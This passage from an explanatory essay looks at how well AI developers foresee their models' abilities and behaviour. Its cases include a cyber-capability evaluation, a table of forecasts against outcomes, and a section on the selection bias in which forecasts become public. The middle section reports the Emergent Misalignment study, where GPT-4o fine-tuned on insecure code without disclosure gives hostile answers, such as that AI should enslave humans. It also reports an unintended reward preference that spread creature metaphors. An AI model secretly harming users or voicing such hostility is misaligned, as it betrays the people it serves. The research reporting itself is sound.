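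The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. OODA Loop reproduces the institute's assessment in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had tracked cyber skills since 2023 and made its tests harder over time. Someone who followed those results would have expected a better model in 2026, even if not one quite this good.

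### Changes in behaviour

GPT-4.5 and Mythos Preview did worse or better than expected at tasks people cared about or had thought to test. Some surprises are instead about how a model behaves. Betley and colleagues described the best-known one in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaws. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

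When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. Plausibly, the first version taught the model to act like someone who secretly harms users, and the model carried this over to other topics.

Unlike most of the other cases, this one includes a record of what experts expected. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. They rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey is valuable because it came before the announcement, after which some readers said the result was obvious, much as some people came to remember GPT-3 as obvious. But rating a result as surprising is a weaker test than making a forecast,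 and the respondents had not been thinking about this experiment beforehand.

A more harmless example comes from OpenAI, whose models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers where they didn't belong. The habit was still there in GPT-5.5. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to training for an optional "nerdy" personality. The scoring used in reinforcement learning had tended to favour answers with creature metaphors, although nobody had intended this, and the habit then spread to answers given without that personality. The habit was easy to explain once OpenAI had found this preference, but the company found it only after GPT-5.5's training had begun.

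Scaling laws would not have helped developers predict either behavior. The amount of compute was not the cause, and nobody had a reason to measure hostility after training a model on code, or mentions of goblins after training one on personality. Both behaviors belong with the abilities that nobody has thought to test, though neither is an ability in the ordinary sense.

### Whether surprises have become rarer

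The table sorts the cases by the kind of prediction involved.

| Case | Kind of prediction | Expectation | Outcome | Evidence of the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | loss | predictable from earlier models | as predicted, according to OpenAI | statements after the event |
| GPT-4.5 | overall ability | disputed | on trend or too low | Chen on one side, unnamed sources on the other |
| GPT-4.5 | particular ability | better programming | fell short | unnamed sources |
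| Claude 3.5 Opus | overall ability | a gain in line with its size and cost | a smaller gain | one unnamed source |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | overall ability | a substantial improvement | never released | press reports |
| Claude Mythos Preview | particular ability | no published forecast | a "step-change" in cyber skills | only the unusual release |
| GPT-4o trained on insecure code | not thought of | no general hostility | hostile answers on other topics | survey before publication |

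Nobody can use such a list to calculate how often developers are surprised, because surprises make news and correct forecasts seldom do. Suppose companies make 100 forecasts in a year, 10 of them fail, and the public hears about 8 of the failures and 3 of the successes. Almost three-quarters of the forecasts the public hears about would be failures, although only a tenth of all forecasts failed. If companies later made 200 forecasts a year and only 5% failed, there would still be 10 failures, so a reader of the news would notice no improvement.

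Selection also works in the other direction, because a company that publishes a forecast can choose one that worked. OpenAI showed a graph for only one of the six groups of programming problems in its GPT-4 forecasts, and Meta showed one benchmark for Llama 3. Press reports of failures and company reports of successes therefore don't show how common either is.

Developers also have reasons to claim foresight. Chen was speaking hours before a product launch, to an interviewer who had asked whether scaling had hit a wall, and OpenAI's spending plans depended on scaling continuing to work. His statement would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the projection before training the model. The unnamed sources may have had motives of their own, but two news organisations reported similar problems months before anyone could test the model, and its weak programming results later confirmed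 those reports.

A company can also benefit from claiming surprise, since a model that surprises its makers sounds powerful, so some caution is warranted about Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic accepted real costs by restricting access and offering the chosen organisations up to $100 million in usage credits, and the AI Security Institute independently found that the model was a step up.

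Developers may now discover some surprises earlier than they did with GPT-3. Users outside OpenAI worked out how to make GPT-3 reason step by step months after its release. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's cyber skills before the public had access because it was testing for such things. But better testing doesn't make forecasts made before training more accurate, and it did not catch everything. Outside researchers found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o about nine months after OpenAI released it.
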